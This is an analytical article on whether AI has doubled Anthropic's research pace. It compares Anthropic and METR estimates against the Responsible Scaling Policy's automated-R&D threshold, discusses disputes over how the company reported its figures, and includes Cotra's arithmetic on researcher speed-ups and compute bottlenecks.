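METR's figure also includes acceleration from causes other than AI, which Anthropic's finding excludes. If growth is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, then AI alone raised growth to about 1.7 times the old rate. That is consistent with Anthropic's September finding of less than two, and not far above the "at least 1.5" that thezvi cites from that month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The same calculation gives 1.4 and 2.4 at the ends of METR's confidence interval.

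| Claim | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August | Research speed with AI and without it | Less than 2 |
| Anthropic, September | Sustained acceleration due to AI | Less than 2 |
| METR, November | Growth in test scores after and before October 2025 | 1.9 |
| The same, AI's part only | As above, with AI causing 80% of the increase | About 1.7 |

How Anthropic presented its numbers is still disputed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public August report with the private version that METR read. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator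 in the private report. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

A twofold speedup matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, sets a threshold there. As Cotra (2026) summarises the test in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more compute or other inputs. On this wording, AI's contribution alone does not have to double the rate of progress.

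Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed it, but agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. However, if Anthropic's growth before October 2025 was unusually slow, METR's baseline is lower than the policy's "fastest sustained rate", and the true ratio is further from two.

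### What a doubling implies about the researchers

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, because progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms. Suppose each used to add one unit of progress a year. For the total to double from two units to four while compute still adds one, algorithms have to add three, so they have to improve three times as fast. If compute supplied only a third of earlier progress, algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

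Researchers also need compute for their experiments. If research effort depends equally on labour and experiments, and the two multiply, tripling it through labour alone takes nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra starts from a factor of 2 to 3 for algorithms, which implies a factor of 4 to 9 for labour. She then raises today's labour figure to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

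She notes that this is surprisingly close to the 12 that staff reported. The match is less impressive because she says her figure is very uncertain, and the staff figure comes from an informal poll. The result also depends heavily on the starting point. With METR's estimate of 1.4 instead of 2, and equal contributions from compute and algorithms, the first two steps give a labour speed-up of only about three.

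Her calculation also bears on the dispute about compute bottlenecks. If labour is a poor substitute for experiments, a true doubling of overall progress would mean Anthropic had also greatly expanded or improved its experiments. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in its current view.

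Cotra's most alarming claim is that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Compounding requires the loop to be above the growth threshold, which one year of faster progress cannot establish. The pace may have levelled off at a higher rate or may still be rising, and a handful of models is too few to tell which.

Even a steady pace at the new level would be informative, because AI's contribution has to keep growing to sustain it. If better models supplied that growth, it would be evidence that AI's gains feed back into its own improvement, but the growth could also come from a laboratory buying more agents every month.

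### What nobody outside can check

In September, before METR's assessment, Ramez Naam wrote a sceptical essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* He interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, the rise in agents' work and spending at OpenAI reflects heavier use more than better research ability. METR's finding doesn't refute this, because it concerns another laboratory and rests mainly on well-specified tasks, where improvement appears first.

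Most of the information that could settle such disputes is unpublished. Sarma and colleagues find no systematic reporting from the leading laboratories or hardware companies on the share of research that is automated, the compute used for AI-directed experiments, or how far improvements in models trace back to ideas from AI. Anthropic's index begins to measure the share of automation, but it covers only one company and uses that company's own models as judges.

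Figures on compute would help to show how much of the progress comes from better agents and how much from running more of them. If progress doubled while AI-directed experiments used ten times the compute, much of the acceleration might come from the extra compute. Tracing improvements to their sources would show whether AI contributes important ideas or mainly carries out those of human researchers. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks, including where it stands relative to the threshold.
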